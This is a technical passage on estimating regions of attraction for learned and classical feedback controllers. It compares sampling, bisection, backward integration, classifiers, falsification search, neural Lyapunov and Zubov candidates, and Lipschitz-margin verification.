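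Schultz and colleagues tested whether sampled fractions stay accurate when rounding errors change where individual starts end up. They simulated a driven, damped pendulum with four main end states and fractal boundaries between their regions, then repeated the simulations with progressively fewer digits in every operation. Some of the 50 starts they tracked individually ended in different states at different precisions. However, the fractions estimated from 1,000 starts mostly stayed within one standard error of the most precise estimate. Errors that move starts across a boundary in opposite directions tend to cancel in the total, so a fraction can be reliable even when a map of individual labels is not.

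Riddled regions are worse, because every neighbourhood of a state that returns, however small, contains a positive volume of states that do not. Schultz and colleagues used a mathematical map with three intermingled regions of this kind. Changing the numerical precision changed the estimated fractions by up to 50 per cent, far more than the sampling error. The estimates varied less for a box close to one of the end states, where that state's own region takes up most of the space.

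A setpoint that passes the eigenvalue test cannot have a riddled region of attraction if the closed loop responds continuously to its state. The region is open, so each state that returns to the setpoint has a small neighbourhood that also returns. Thin alternating bands of returning and non-returning states can still look riddled at computer precision.

To check whether rounding matters, Schultz and colleagues suggest running the count twice, for example in single and double precision. If the two fractions differ by less than the standard error, rounding has no significant effect. Neural networks usually run in single precision, so for a learned controller, the more precise run must also use double precision for the policy's weights and arithmetic.

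Puy, Daza and colleagues (2022), in *A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy*, test for a fractal edge using a single grid of labels. They place many small discs across the edge and compute the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ for each, where pᵢ is the share of the disc that belongs to region i. A smooth edge looks straight at small scales, and the average entropy for a straight edge is 0.4395. With discs five grid steps in radius, an average clearly below 0.44 or above about 0.49 therefore indicates a fractal edge. The test can miss some fractal edges, and the paper gives a worked procedure only for two dimensions.

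An intricate map may also be an artefact of the simulation. Groisman (2026) reports in *The tentacles landscape* that standard optimisers used in studies of packed spheres assigned starts to the wrong regions and produced spurious fractal-looking shapes. A fixed horizon can have a similar effect. In *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), one region appears speckled because its starts take different lengths of time to settle. Lengthening the horizon and shortening the integration step are therefore worth trying before calling an edge fractal.

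The evidence that learned controllers can have regions of attraction with fractal edges is indirect. Young and Pugeault found that the total reward of a walking policy varied in a fractal pattern with its starting state. In one example, changes of 0.0005 degrees in the torso angle led to clearly different motion after 50 steps. They measured reward, not regions of attraction, so it is unknown how often learned policies that hold a setpoint have regions with fractal edges.

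### Regions with tentacles

A region with a smooth edge can still be hard to map. Before Zhang and Strogatz, two ways of measuring the regions of the oscillator ring had given different answers. Uniform sampling suggested that the region of a state with q twists has a volume proportional to exp(−kq²). Measuring the distance from each state to its edge and treating the region as a cube suggested that the volume is proportional to exp(−4|q|).

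Zhang and Strogatz repeated both measurements and found that uniform sampling had given the right scaling law. From each settled state, they moved the starting point outwards in 1,000 random directions until the system no longer returned to that state. These escape distances were all similar, which made the region look compact. But the points that uniform sampling had found in the region lay much farther out, with almost no overlap between the two sets of distances. Cubes based on the escape distances covered no more than 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Lines that left a region often re-entered it farther out, and Zhang and Strogatz compare the regions to octopuses, with nearly all of the volume in the tentacles.

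Groisman, De Vita and colleagues (2025) later studied the scaling law for the same ring analytically in *The size of the sync basin resolved*. Groisman proved both the scaling law and the octopus shape for rings with a slightly different coupling. Groisman's formulas for large rings show how misleading local measurements can be. In a ring of 1,000 oscillators, the nearest point of the edge is 2.2 away from the untwisted state. A typical straight line from that state first leaves the region at a distance of about 19, and a typical point in the region is about 57 away.

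Zhang and Strogatz expect tentacled regions in many high-dimensional systems. If every region fitted inside a cube half as wide as the state space, filling a 20-dimensional space would take at least 2²⁰ regions, or about a million. A system with few end states must therefore have regions that stretch across the space. They acknowledge that these regions need not have tentacles, because one region can fill most of the space. A good controller is supposed to achieve this, so the argument does not show that learned controllers have tentacled regions, but it does give a reason to check before assuming that a region is compact.

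### Grids and rays

The most direct way to trace an edge is to label every point of a regular grid and mark where neighbouring labels differ. A fine enough grid is certain to hit a pocket of known size. For the ball of radius 0.05 in two dimensions, this takes 29 points per axis, or 841 runs, which is fewer than random sampling needs for a 95 per cent chance of a hit. In six dimensions, the same guarantee takes 49 points per axis, or almost 14 billion runs.

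Most of these runs do little to locate the edge. Wang, Turner and Mann (2020), in *A Model-Free Sampling Method for Basins of Attraction Using Hybrid Active Learning*, labelled a 40 by 40 grid for a rocking disc that can come to rest tilted left or right. Only 330 of the 1,600 points helped to locate the edge. Cell mapping reduces the computation per grid point by simulating a short run from each cell, recording the cell where the run ends, and following these links from cell to cell. It still needs as many cells as the grid has points, and it treats all the states in a cell as if they behaved alike. Both methods can miss features narrower than the grid spacing.

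Bisection uses fewer runs per edge point:

1. Choose a direction from the setpoint and find a distance at which the start fails.
2. Simulate from the midpoint between the largest known returning distance and the smallest known failing one.
3. Replace one of the two distances according to the label, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

Eleven halvings reduce an interval of length 2 to less than 0.001, but the number of rays needed grows quickly with dimension. In two dimensions, 18 rays are enough to put every direction within 10 degrees of a tested one. In six dimensions, this takes at least 37,000 rays, and so about 400,000 runs at 11 per ray.

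To turn edge points into a region, the engineer has to assume that the region is star-shaped, meaning that every state between the setpoint and the edge point on a ray also returns. The one-dimensional map described earlier violates this assumption because its region consists of two separate intervals, from −2.79 to −2.46 and from −1 to 1. Suppose that the first failing start is at −5. The midpoint, −2.5, returns, so the search closes in on −2.79. This point is on the region's edge, but filling in everything between it and zero wrongly includes the states between −2.46 and −1.

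Moving outwards in small steps, as Zhang and Strogatz did, finds the first exit more reliably but takes more runs, and it can still miss a band of failing states thinner than the step. It also misses any part of the region beyond the first exit, which is acceptable for an inner estimate.

### Running the loop backwards

When time is reversed, trajectories approach the edge. In the scalar example, reversing time gives dx/dt = x − x³, and a state that starts at 0.1 moves towards 1. After five time units it reaches 0.998, which is also the largest starting state that counts as returned with a horizon of 5 and a tolerance of 0.1.

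In a loop with two states, the edge often consists of trajectories that lead into a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts along one direction and repels along another. Tracing such an edge takes four steps:

1. Find the unstable equilibria of the closed loop with a root-finding algorithm.
2. Linearise the loop at each saddle and find the direction along which it attracts.
3. Start a tiny distance from the saddle on either side along that direction.
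4. Integrate the closed-loop equations backwards in time.

Two backward runs per saddle can trace a curve that would otherwise take hundreds of grid points to map. The method traces only the parts of the edge that belong to equilibria the engineer has located, so it misses any part that belongs to an undiscovered saddle or an unstable cycle. With more than two states, the edge is a surface or a higher-dimensional set, and covering it takes many backward runs, which tend to bunch together in some places and spread apart in others.

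Alternatively, the engineer can integrate backwards in time from the boundary of a terminal set. Apart from numerical error, every state reached this way returns to the terminal set, because integrating forwards retraces the same path. Longer backward runs cover a larger region.

Both versions need a model of the plant, so they do not work in physical experiments. Fast, stable parts of the loop also become highly unstable when simulated backward. For example, if a filter's memory decays as exp(−10t), its errors grow by a factor of about 22,000 in one unit of backward time. With a digital controller, several earlier states, or none, may lead to the same next state, so the engineer has to solve for the earlier states at every step and follow each of them.

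### Classifiers and samples near the predicted edge

A classifier is a function fitted to labelled starts that predicts the label of a new one. *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (2021) trained a neural network to predict which of two end states each start of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model, would reach. The network's accuracy fell as the regions became more intertwined. A trained classifier labels a state almost instantly, but it also assigns labels in areas where it had no training data.

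Active learning lets the current classifier choose the next simulations. *Predicting trajectory behaviour via machine-learned invariant manifolds* (2021) describes a version that starts with a grid of 5 by 5 points and adds new ones at random places on the predicted edge. Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure:

1. Lay out a pool of unlabelled starts, and simulate random ones until both labels have appeared.
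2. Give the states along each trajectory the same label as its start.
3. Fit a classifier to all the labelled states.
4. Simulate an unlabelled start near the predicted edge, preferring one with a long expected trajectory.
5. In the next round, simulate the start farthest from any labelled state instead, then continue alternating.

They tested this on a magnetic oscillator with two resting positions and scored the resulting maps with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and falsely included states. Uniform sampling needed 1,225 simulations to score 0.9, and the full procedure needed 35. Most of the reduction came from labelling whole trajectories, which alone cut uniform sampling to 64 simulations.

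Sampling only near the predicted edge did worse. It reached a score of 0.6 after seven simulations but had not reached 0.8 after 100, because it kept refining one stretch of the edge and left others undiscovered. Within a limited box, the boundary between two regions can appear as several separate pieces, and Wang and colleagues' result shows how easily a search can miss some of them. This weakens their argument that there is no need to check inside a region because two regions share a single continuous boundary. The exploratory simulations in step 5 reduce the risk of missing pieces, but in six dimensions they leave large gaps between samples.

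When whole trajectories are labelled, the states have to include the controller's memory. For the constraint-respecting region, the label of a failed trajectory applies only to the states before its last violation, because later states may be acceptable starts. F1 treats false inclusions and false exclusions alike, so a high score does not mean the map is an inner estimate. An engineer who wants an inner estimate can raise the classifier's threshold for predicting a return, but this wrongly excludes more states.

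### Searching for failing starts

An optimiser can search for failures directly if each simulation produces a score that rises as the start gets closer to failing. The time to return is one such score. In the scalar example, starts nearer the edge take longer to return, so a search that favours slow returns moves towards the edge. For plant limits, a natural score is the largest excursion along the trajectory. The engineer runs the optimiser from many random states in the box, simulates each start it proposes, and records the failures.

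*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) describes a search for the weakest disturbance that pushes a system out of its region. The search finds where the region is thinnest and which direction is most dangerous. Random rays are poor at finding this point in high dimensions. In Groisman's ring of 1,000 oscillators, the nearest edge lies in directions that push two neighbouring oscillators apart, and a typical ray travels almost nine times as far before it first leaves the region.

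A search can take thousands of simulations, depending on the number of restarts. It works only where the score has a slope to follow. If a small pocket of failing states is surrounded by states that return quickly, scores farther away don't indicate where the pocket is, and the optimiser may stop at a slow but successful start. Methods that differentiate through the simulation also work poorly on chaotic loops, where gradients grow very large.

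One failure that reproduces in an accurate simulation proves that an estimate includes a state it should not. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* estimates a region by simulating to find starts whose trajectories leave a candidate set, and repeats this until it finds none. The strength of that final result depends on how well the search covered the set, which the number of simulations alone does not measure.

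### Why adaptive samples need a separate test

The binomial formula assumes that each run has the same probability of failing and that the runs are independent. Adaptive methods break both assumptions because they use earlier results to choose later starts. In the scalar example, one start in ten returns when the box runs from −10 to 10. About half of the starts placed close to 1 and −1 return, whatever the size of the box. That proportion depends on the placement rule, so it doesn't measure the size of the region.

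A related mistake is to count labels copied along a trajectory as independent samples. A thousand random starts with 100 states recorded on each trajectory give 100,000 labels but only 1,000 independent runs. If every run returns, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, not 0.003 per cent.

If an adaptive method draws each start from a known probability density, the engineer can correct the average by weighting each label by the box's density divided by the density used to draw that start. The density used must be positive everywhere in the box, and the weighted average needs its own error calculation.

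A simpler solution is to use adaptive samples to build the estimate and fresh random ones to test it. Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) do this for controllers that steer vehicles along a path in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*. They learn a function whose sublevel sets serve as estimates, and use counterexamples from a search to choose the level. Once everything is fixed, they test the region on new independent samples, so a statistical bound applies to the result. If the engineer changes the region in response to a failure in that test, those samples have been used to build the estimate, and the next test needs new ones.

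## Checking a candidate Lyapunov function on sampled states

The methods so far label each initial state by simulating its trajectory. With a candidate Lyapunov function V, an engineer can instead check how fast V changes at each sampled state. The Lyapunov argument requires V to decrease everywhere in a sublevel set except at the setpoint, but sampling tests this at only finitely many states. The quality of the estimate therefore depends on the choice of V and on how V changes between the samples.

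### Where candidates come from

The simplest candidate is the quadratic form already used for terminal sets, V = xᵀPx, where P solves AᵀP + PA = −Q for the linearised loop dx/dt = Ax and a positive definite matrix Q. *A fast sampling method for estimating the domain of attraction* (Najafi, Babuška and Lopes, 2016) uses this candidate for a hanging pendulum with friction, whose angle x₁ and speed x₂ obey dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − 0.5x₂. Setting Q to the identity matrix gives V = 2.25x₁² + x₁x₂ + 2x₂².

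The ellipsoidal sublevel sets of a quadratic form are a poor fit for a region of any other shape. In an early work on learned candidates, *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) used V = φ(x)ᵀφ(x) instead, where φ is a neural network. They restricted the layers so that φ is zero only at the setpoint, which keeps V positive everywhere else whatever the training does. They then trained V to separate states labelled safe from states labelled unsafe, so that one of its levels would follow the edge of the region. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos add a network to a quadratic form:

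V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx

Subtracting φ(0) makes V zero at the setpoint, and the quadratic term makes it positive elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate as a by-product. Many algorithms train a second network to approximate the value function, which is the discounted cost of following the policy from a given state:

J(x₀) = ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …

Here ℓₖ is the cost at step k, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A state far from the setpoint usually costs more, so J tends to fall along a good trajectory. But it need not fall at every step. Since J(x₀) = ℓ₀ + γJ(x₁), the change over one step is

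J(x₁) − J(x₀) = [(1 − γ)J(x₀) − ℓ₀] / γ

which is negative only if the immediate cost ℓ₀ exceeds (1 − γ)J(x₀). With γ = 0.99, a state that costs 1 now and 200 in total leads to a state with a value of 201, even if the plant is on its way back. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) therefore add a trained correction φ and a small quadratic term:

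V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + β‖x‖²

### Zubov's equation

An ordinary Lyapunov function gives an inner estimate that may be much smaller than the true region. Zubov's equation describes a function W whose value gives the region exactly. W is zero at the setpoint, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the edge, and satisfies

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

where dx/dt = f(x) is the closed loop and Ψ is a chosen function that is positive away from the setpoint. The factor 1 − W makes the decrease fade to nothing at the edge, where trajectories no longer approach the setpoint.

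One solution, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) use in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, comes directly from simulation:

W(x₀) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt )

The integral adds up the distance from the setpoint along the whole trajectory, much like the truncated sum described earlier. It is finite if the state converges quickly enough and infinite if the state stays away. The tanh then maps an infinite value to 1.

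For the scalar example dx/dt = −x + x³, with p = 2 and a = 1, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x₀²) and W is x²/(2 − x²), which reaches 1 exactly at x = ±1. The simpler function V = x² also solves Zubov's equation here, because its rate of change is −2x²(1 − x²), which has the required form with Ψ = 2x². For most loops no formula exists, so a network has to approximate W. Its approximation errors matter most near the edge of the region of attraction, where the true rate of decrease is close to zero.

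### Searching for the largest level

Given a candidate, a level-set search looks for the largest usable sublevel set:

1. Draw states from a bounded box around the setpoint.
2. Compute V and its rate of change at each state. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, compute the change in V over one step.
3. Find the lowest value of V at any sampled state where V fails to decrease.
4. Find the lowest value of V on the surface of the box.
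5. Choose a level below both values.

In the scalar example with V = x² and 500 random samples between −1.5 and 1.5, V decreases when 0 < |x| < 1, so the exact level is 1. The nearest violating and passing samples each lie 0.003 from the edge on average, where V is about 1.006 and 0.994 respectively. Reporting the violating sample's value would include initial states with |x| just above 1, from which x diverges. If the sampling box runs only from −0.8 to 0.8, no sample fails, and step 4 limits the level to 0.64.

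Najafi and colleagues give two versions of the search. The memoryless version keeps only the lowest violating value found so far, so it approaches the exact level from above. The version with memory also stores the value of V at each passing sample. If a new violation is below the current estimate, the estimate drops to the largest stored value below that violation. For the pendulum, the exact level is 9.287. With 500 samples, the memoryless version gave 9.702, which makes the ellipse's area 4.5 per cent too large, and the version with memory gave 9.174.

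Najafi and colleagues also compared sampled levels with published results from optimisation methods, using 1,000 samples on each of nine systems with two or three states. Each search took less than 17 milliseconds. The sampled level was higher than the published one for all six quadratic candidates, and they count one of these, 2.318 against 2.09, as more accurate. Minimising V along the curve where it stops decreasing gives the exact level, about 2.304. The sampled level is closer to this than the published one, but it is too high, so the estimated region includes states where V does not decrease. The sampled level for their first system is also too high, at 4.112 against an exact level of about 4.095.

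Neither version includes step 4, and the omission matters when the box is small. If V = x₁² + x₂² and the box is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a passing sample near a corner has V near 2. The circle at that level extends about 0.41 beyond each side of the square, into untested states.

### Sampling only the boundaries of level sets

Samples far outside the current estimate contribute little. Najafi and colleagues found that the bounds converged fastest when most samples were drawn near the boundary of the largest valid level so far, although 500 such samples took 27.4 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 for uniform ones. In *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025) sample only boundaries. They raise the level in steps, test states on the boundary of each sublevel set, and stop at the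 first level where V fails to decrease at a sample. For a quadratic V(x) = xᵀPx, they can generate a state on the boundary at level c from a random unit vector z, using x = √c P^(−1/2) z. A neural candidate has no such formula, so finding each boundary point requires a search.

The paper's example is an unstable linear plant with two states and a neural controller trained to imitate a conventional one. The search took 5.45 seconds and returned an ellipse with an area of about 570. The paper's theory relies on bounds on the network's output that hold while the plant's measured output is between 0 and 12.2. The ellipse includes states where the measured output is about 16, so only the samples support the estimate in the outer part of the ellipse.

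Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues state that decrease everywhere on the boundary puts the set inside the region of attraction. In continuous time it does prevent trajectories from leaving, but they could still settle somewhere inside. Consider the loop

dx/dt = −x(x² − 0.52)(x² − 0.54)

with V = x². V rises when x² is between 0.52 and 0.54 and falls on either side of that band. A search that tests the levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1 finds no violation, but every start between 0.735 and 1 settles near 0.735. Five hundred random samples spread between −1 and 1 would have a 99.9 per cent chance of hitting the band. Boundary samples are therefore useful for locating the limiting level, but the engineer also has to sample the interior. With a digital controller, interior samples are needed even to check that trajectories stay inside, because a state can jump over the boundary in one step.

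### Training against counterexamples

When a search finds violations, the engineer can lower the level or change the candidate. Counterexample-guided training changes the candidate in a loop:

1. Adjust V, and often the controller as well, to reduce the violations at a stored set of states.
2. Search for new states where V fails to decrease.
3. Add them to the stored set and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing.

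The search in step 2 can follow gradients from many random starting points. Li and colleagues maximise the smallest of three numbers: V − c′, c − V and the rate of change of V. This minimum is positive only at states where V is rising and lies between c′ and c. Training then penalises any positive rate of change at the states found. A formal solver, which either finds a violation or shows that none exists, can replace the gradient search.

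Chang, Roohi and Gao used such a solver in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), an early method for training V and a neural controller together. Li and colleagues point out that this method did not make the controller output the right action at the setpoint, so the setpoint might not be an equilibrium and the convergence guarantee was unsound. Their own controller applies the correction described earlier, subtracting the network's output at the setpoint, and also keeps the input within its limit:

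u(x) = c_u tanh( N(x) − N(0) + tanh⁻¹(u*/c_u) )

where N is the network, c_u is the input limit and u* is the input that holds the plant at the setpoint.

The loop also needs a reasonable starting point. If V and the controller are poor, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Li and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage that trains V to approximate a solution of Zubov's equation. Half the samples come from inside the current estimate and half from states where V is close to 1. Uniform sampling would rarely provide this mixture, since the region they found for a pole on a cart fills less than 1 per cent of the training box. The box itself grows to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. To avoid simulating to convergence, the training uses the identity

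W(x₀) = tanh( a ∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T)) )

which needs a trajectory of only length T. A value as short as 0.01 seconds was enough to help.

An ablation study on a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor tested what each part of the method contributes. With random samples in the first stage, or with the counterexample loop alone, no run produced a controller that passed any check. With the first stage alone, every run passed a test of simulated trajectories, but none passed a search for states where V fails to decrease. Trajectories that all converge are therefore weak evidence that a particular V decreases.

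### Region sizes since 2025

The table compares the mean volumes that Li and colleagues report with the largest mean volume among three earlier methods. Volumes are in the units of each system's states.

| System | States | Best earlier method | Li and colleagues | Strongest check passed over the whole estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | Formal verifier |
| Pendulum, larger torque limit | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Formal verifier |
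| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Formal verifier |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | Gradient search |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | none | 43,100 | Gradient search |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories |

In high dimensions, moderate differences along each axis multiply into a large volume ratio. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, which is equivalent to a factor of about 7 along each of the six axes. Each method also trains its own controller and therefore has a different true region, so the comparison does not separate better estimation from better control. The three earlier methods work in discrete time and use a fixed training box that in some cases limited their estimates.

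The evidence weakens as the state dimension grows. For the 12-state quadrotor, longer searches kept finding states where V fails to decrease, even after prolonged counterexample training. More than a million trajectories simulated from the estimated region all converged. This is good evidence that trajectories from most of the region converge, but it comes entirely from simulation, not from the Lyapunov argument.

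Bechihi and Kapnopoulos worked on a smaller scale, with two systems of two state variables each and no learned controller. Their training directly maximises the size of the estimate. It counts the states on a 50 by 50 grid for which V decreases at every grid state with an equal or lower value of V, then adjusts the network to raise this count. Many other methods first enlarge the zone where V decreases and then fit a sublevel set inside it, which can leave much of the zone outside the estimate. For the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, the composite candidate gave a visibly larger region than two quadratic ones and came close to the true boundary. A solver then checked the states between grid points, and the violations it found lay at the boundary of the estimate. The result supports the composite form for systems with two state variables, but with six, a grid with 50 points per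 axis would need more than 15 billion points.

### Decrease over several steps

Some policies move away from the setpoint before they return to it. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gain speed, and a function that decreases at every step along such a path is hard to find. Long and colleagues ask instead that a weighted average of V over the next M steps be below its current value:

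(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x₀)

The weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1. If V were at least V(x₀) at all of the next M steps, the left-hand side would also be at least V(x₀), which contradicts the condition. So V must drop below its current value at one of those steps. Repeating the argument from that step gives a sequence of decreasing values at most M steps apart, and Long and colleagues prove that the state converges.

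For the linear plant x₁ = 2x₀ + u₀ with cost x² + u², the optimal discounted policy is stable whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 1/3. A one-step certificate built from the value function and a quadratic term proves stability only for γ above 0.809. A two-step certificate lowers this threshold to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3.

They then tested fixed policies from the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. For a pendulum swinging up with limited torque, M was 15, and the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states. For a pole on a cart, M was 20, and the condition held at all one million sampled states. The tests left out a small ball around the setpoint because such policies often settle near the setpoint instead of reaching it.

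In a separate experiment, controllers and certificates were trained together and then checked with a formal verifier. The certified volume for the pendulum grew from 42.9 with one step to 89.6 with three. For a path-following vehicle it grew from 21.8 to 23.9, and for a planar quadrotor with six states from 103.3 to 113.5. The benefit thus seems to depend heavily on the plant. Verification also took longer with more steps.

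A trajectory can leave the sublevel set for up to M − 1 steps before returning to a lower level, so the set may not be invariant, though it is still an inner estimate of the region of attraction. To find the region where trajectories also stay within the plant's limits, an engineer has to check the intermediate states too.

### Violations between the samples

States between the samples can violate the condition even when no sampled state does, as happens with the swing-up pendulum. No continuous policy can bring a pendulum upright from every state. If one could, a circle of starting states covering every angle would contract over time into a small patch around the upright position. But the pendulum's states form a cylinder, and a circle that runs once around a cylinder cannot contract to a patch without breaking. PPO and SAC networks that receive the angle as a sine and a cosine give continuous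 policies, so some states must fail the multi-step condition, although all 10,000 samples passed. The failing states may occupy very little volume, but the 100 per cent pass rate does not support a claim about the whole state space.

Sampling can miss a small region where the candidate violates the Lyapunov conditions. The chance of this rises steeply with the number of state variables, as does the chance of missing initial states from which the controller fails. To rule out such regions, the engineer needs either a formal verifier or a margin large enough to cover the gaps between samples.

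### Good states that a poor candidate rejects

A violation is evidence against the candidate, but the plant may still return to the setpoint from that state. In the stable linear loop from earlier, dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −y, the candidate V = x² + y² increases at every point on the line x = y except the setpoint. Every sublevel set therefore contains violations, and with enough samples the search returns a level close to zero. Solving the matrix equation for the same loop gives V = 0.5x² + 5xy + 25.5y², which decreases everywhere except at the setpoint.

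A candidate V that works well near the setpoint can still give too small a region of attraction farther out. Najafi and colleagues' pendulum returns from rest at any angle short of the inverted position at 3.14 radians, because friction only removes energy. Their ellipse at the exact level of 9.287 reaches only 2.03 radians at zero speed. More samples would not recover the missing states, so the engineer needs either a different V or simulations from those states to see how many return.

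### Violations near the setpoint

Learned candidates commonly fail close to the setpoint, where the rate of decrease is tiny and a small error can change its sign. In the scalar example, suppose training puts the minimum of V at 0.005 instead of 0, so that V = (x − 0.005)². Between 0 and 0.005, the state moves towards 0 and away from the minimum, so V rises. V is close to its minimum at these violations, so a search that counts them will again return a level close to zero.

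Li and colleagues accept such violations and check V only between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂. If V decreases throughout this band and no trajectory can leave the box, then every trajectory that starts in the set V ≤ c₂ enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ and stays there. This does not prove convergence to the setpoint, but a terminal set that contains the smaller set would complete the argument. In the scalar example, the violations lie within 0.005 of the setpoint, well inside the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.5.

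Bechihi and Kapnopoulos remove the violations by choosing P to match the network. Let g be the gradient of φ at the setpoint, as a row vector, and let P₁ solve the matrix equation with Q equal to the identity. They set

P = αP₁ − gᵀg

with α large enough to keep P positive definite. Near the setpoint the network term is approximately (gx)², which cancels the second part of P. What remains is αxᵀP₁x, a Lyapunov function for the linearised loop. Bounds on the remaining terms give a ball in which V certainly decreases, so the solver can skip it. The method requires the setpoint to be a stable equilibrium, and no choice of P can repair a controller that holds the plant slightly off target.

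### When decrease fails on a small set

Away from the setpoint, a few small violations need not ruin the estimate, because a trajectory may cross them too quickly for V to rise much. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020), in *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems*, make this precise. They consider the states where V lies between two positive levels c₁ and c₂, and call a state bad if V decreases there at a rate of aV or less, for a chosen a > 0. Their theorem requires that:

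- the closed-loop equation and the gradient of V have finite Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast they can change from state to state;
- no equilibrium lies between the two levels;
- V never rises faster than ac₁;
- every connected patch of bad states has a volume below a threshold, which the theorem gives in terms of the other constants.

Trajectories that start slightly below c₂ then never rise above c₂, and end up at or below a level slightly above c₁.

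The proof uses the volume of a patch of bad states to limit how long a trajectory can stay in it. If V is rising at some state, the Lipschitz constants ensure that all states within a certain distance are bad too, so a trajectory along which V rises is surrounded by a tube of bad states. A patch of limited volume can contain only a short tube, and since the state never stops moving, it soon leaves the patch. Outside the patch, V falls faster than it rose inside.

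Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-dimensional system that spirals towards the origin, with V = x₁² + x₂². The flow is distorted inside a disc of radius 0.01 centred at (0.8, 0), and V rises along trajectories near the disc's centre. The disc's area is 0.00031, below the threshold of about 0.00039, so the theorem applies, and trajectories starting within about 0.998 of the origin come within 0.7044 of it. They acknowledge that the threshold is conservative. The radius of the tube in their proof is only about a fifth of the disc's.

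Random sampling is one suggested way to bound the volume of the bad set. In this example, the threshold is 0.024 per cent of the area between the two levels, so about 12,400 uniform samples would establish the bound with 95 per cent confidence if all of them passed the stricter test that V falls faster than aV. But the threshold shrinks quickly with dimension, because it depends on the cross-section of the tube. With the same constants and six state variables, the bound would take roughly 700 trillion samples, all passing.

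Two of the theorem's other conditions are also hard to check by sampling. Samples can miss a second equilibrium because it is a single point, yet a trajectory that starts there never leaves, however small the surrounding patch of bad states. The engineer has to rule it out with a separate argument, such as a lower bound on the speed of the state. The Lipschitz constants of a neural controller can be large, which lowers the threshold further, and a candidate built from ReLU units does not meet the theorem's conditions because its gradient is discontinuous.

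*On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs* (Liu and Liberzon, 2019) replaces the limit on volume with a limit on how long any trajectory can stay among the bad states. If that time is short enough for all initial states and inputs, the system converges exponentially. Simulation can measure these times directly, but the theorem requires a bound for every trajectory, and a finite set of runs gives only the longest time observed.

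## Extending a check from sampled points to the states between them

A sample shows that V decreases at one state. Extending that result to neighbouring states requires a bound on how quickly the rate of decrease can change between states. A Lipschitz constant provides this bound, so a finite set of samples can prove that V decreases throughout a region. The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of state variables, and it rises further if the constant is larger than necessary.

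### The margin rule

Let F(x) be the rate of change of V at the state x, which has to be negative. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, F(x) is the change in V over one step. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for F, so that F changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Divide the region into cells, take a sample s in each, and let r be the distance from s to the farthest point of its cell. Then every state x in the cell satisfies

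F(x) ≤ F(s) + L‖x − s‖ ≤ F(s) + Lr

If F(s) is below −Lr, F is negative throughout the cell. If every cell passes, V decreases everywhere in the region.

In the scalar example dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², F is −2x² + 2x⁴ and its slope is −4x + 8x³. Between −0.9 and 0.9, F is steepest at the two ends, where the slope has a magnitude of about 2.23. With samples 0.1 apart, each cell extends 0.05 to either side of its sample, so the margin is 2.23 × 0.05, or about 0.11.

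| Distance of sample from 0 | F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.020 | fails |
| 0.2 | −0.077 | fails |
| 0.3 | −0.164 | passes |
| 0.5 | −0.375 | passes |
| 0.7 | −0.500 | passes |
| 0.9 | −0.308 | passes |

The samples at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 pass too, so V decreases wherever |x| is between 0.25 and 0.9. V also decreases at 0.1 and 0.2, but by less than the margin. A finer grid shrinks the unverified region around the setpoint but can't eliminate it, because F is zero at the setpoint and some cell there always fails. Ten times as many samples shrink the region only from |x| < 0.25 to |x| < 0.075.

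The centre therefore needs a local proof. Here F equals −2x²(1 − x²), and 1 − x² is at least 0.93 when |x| is at most 0.25, so F is negative there except at zero. This completes the proof that V decreases everywhere on the interval from −0.9 to 0.9 except at the setpoint, so the interval is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. With several state variables, the engineer can get the local proof from the linearised loop and a bound on the nonlinear remainder, as for a terminal set.

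### Smaller cells where the margin is thin

Using one constant for the whole region requires more cells than necessary. In the scalar example, the slope reaches 2.23 only at the ends, and near zero it is at most 4|x|. With a separate constant for each cell, the cell from 0.125 to 0.25 passes, then the cell from 0.0625 to 0.125, and so on. Eight such cells on each side reduce the gap around zero from 0.25 to less than 0.001, for a total of 30 cells, whereas a uniform grid with a single constant would need about a million.

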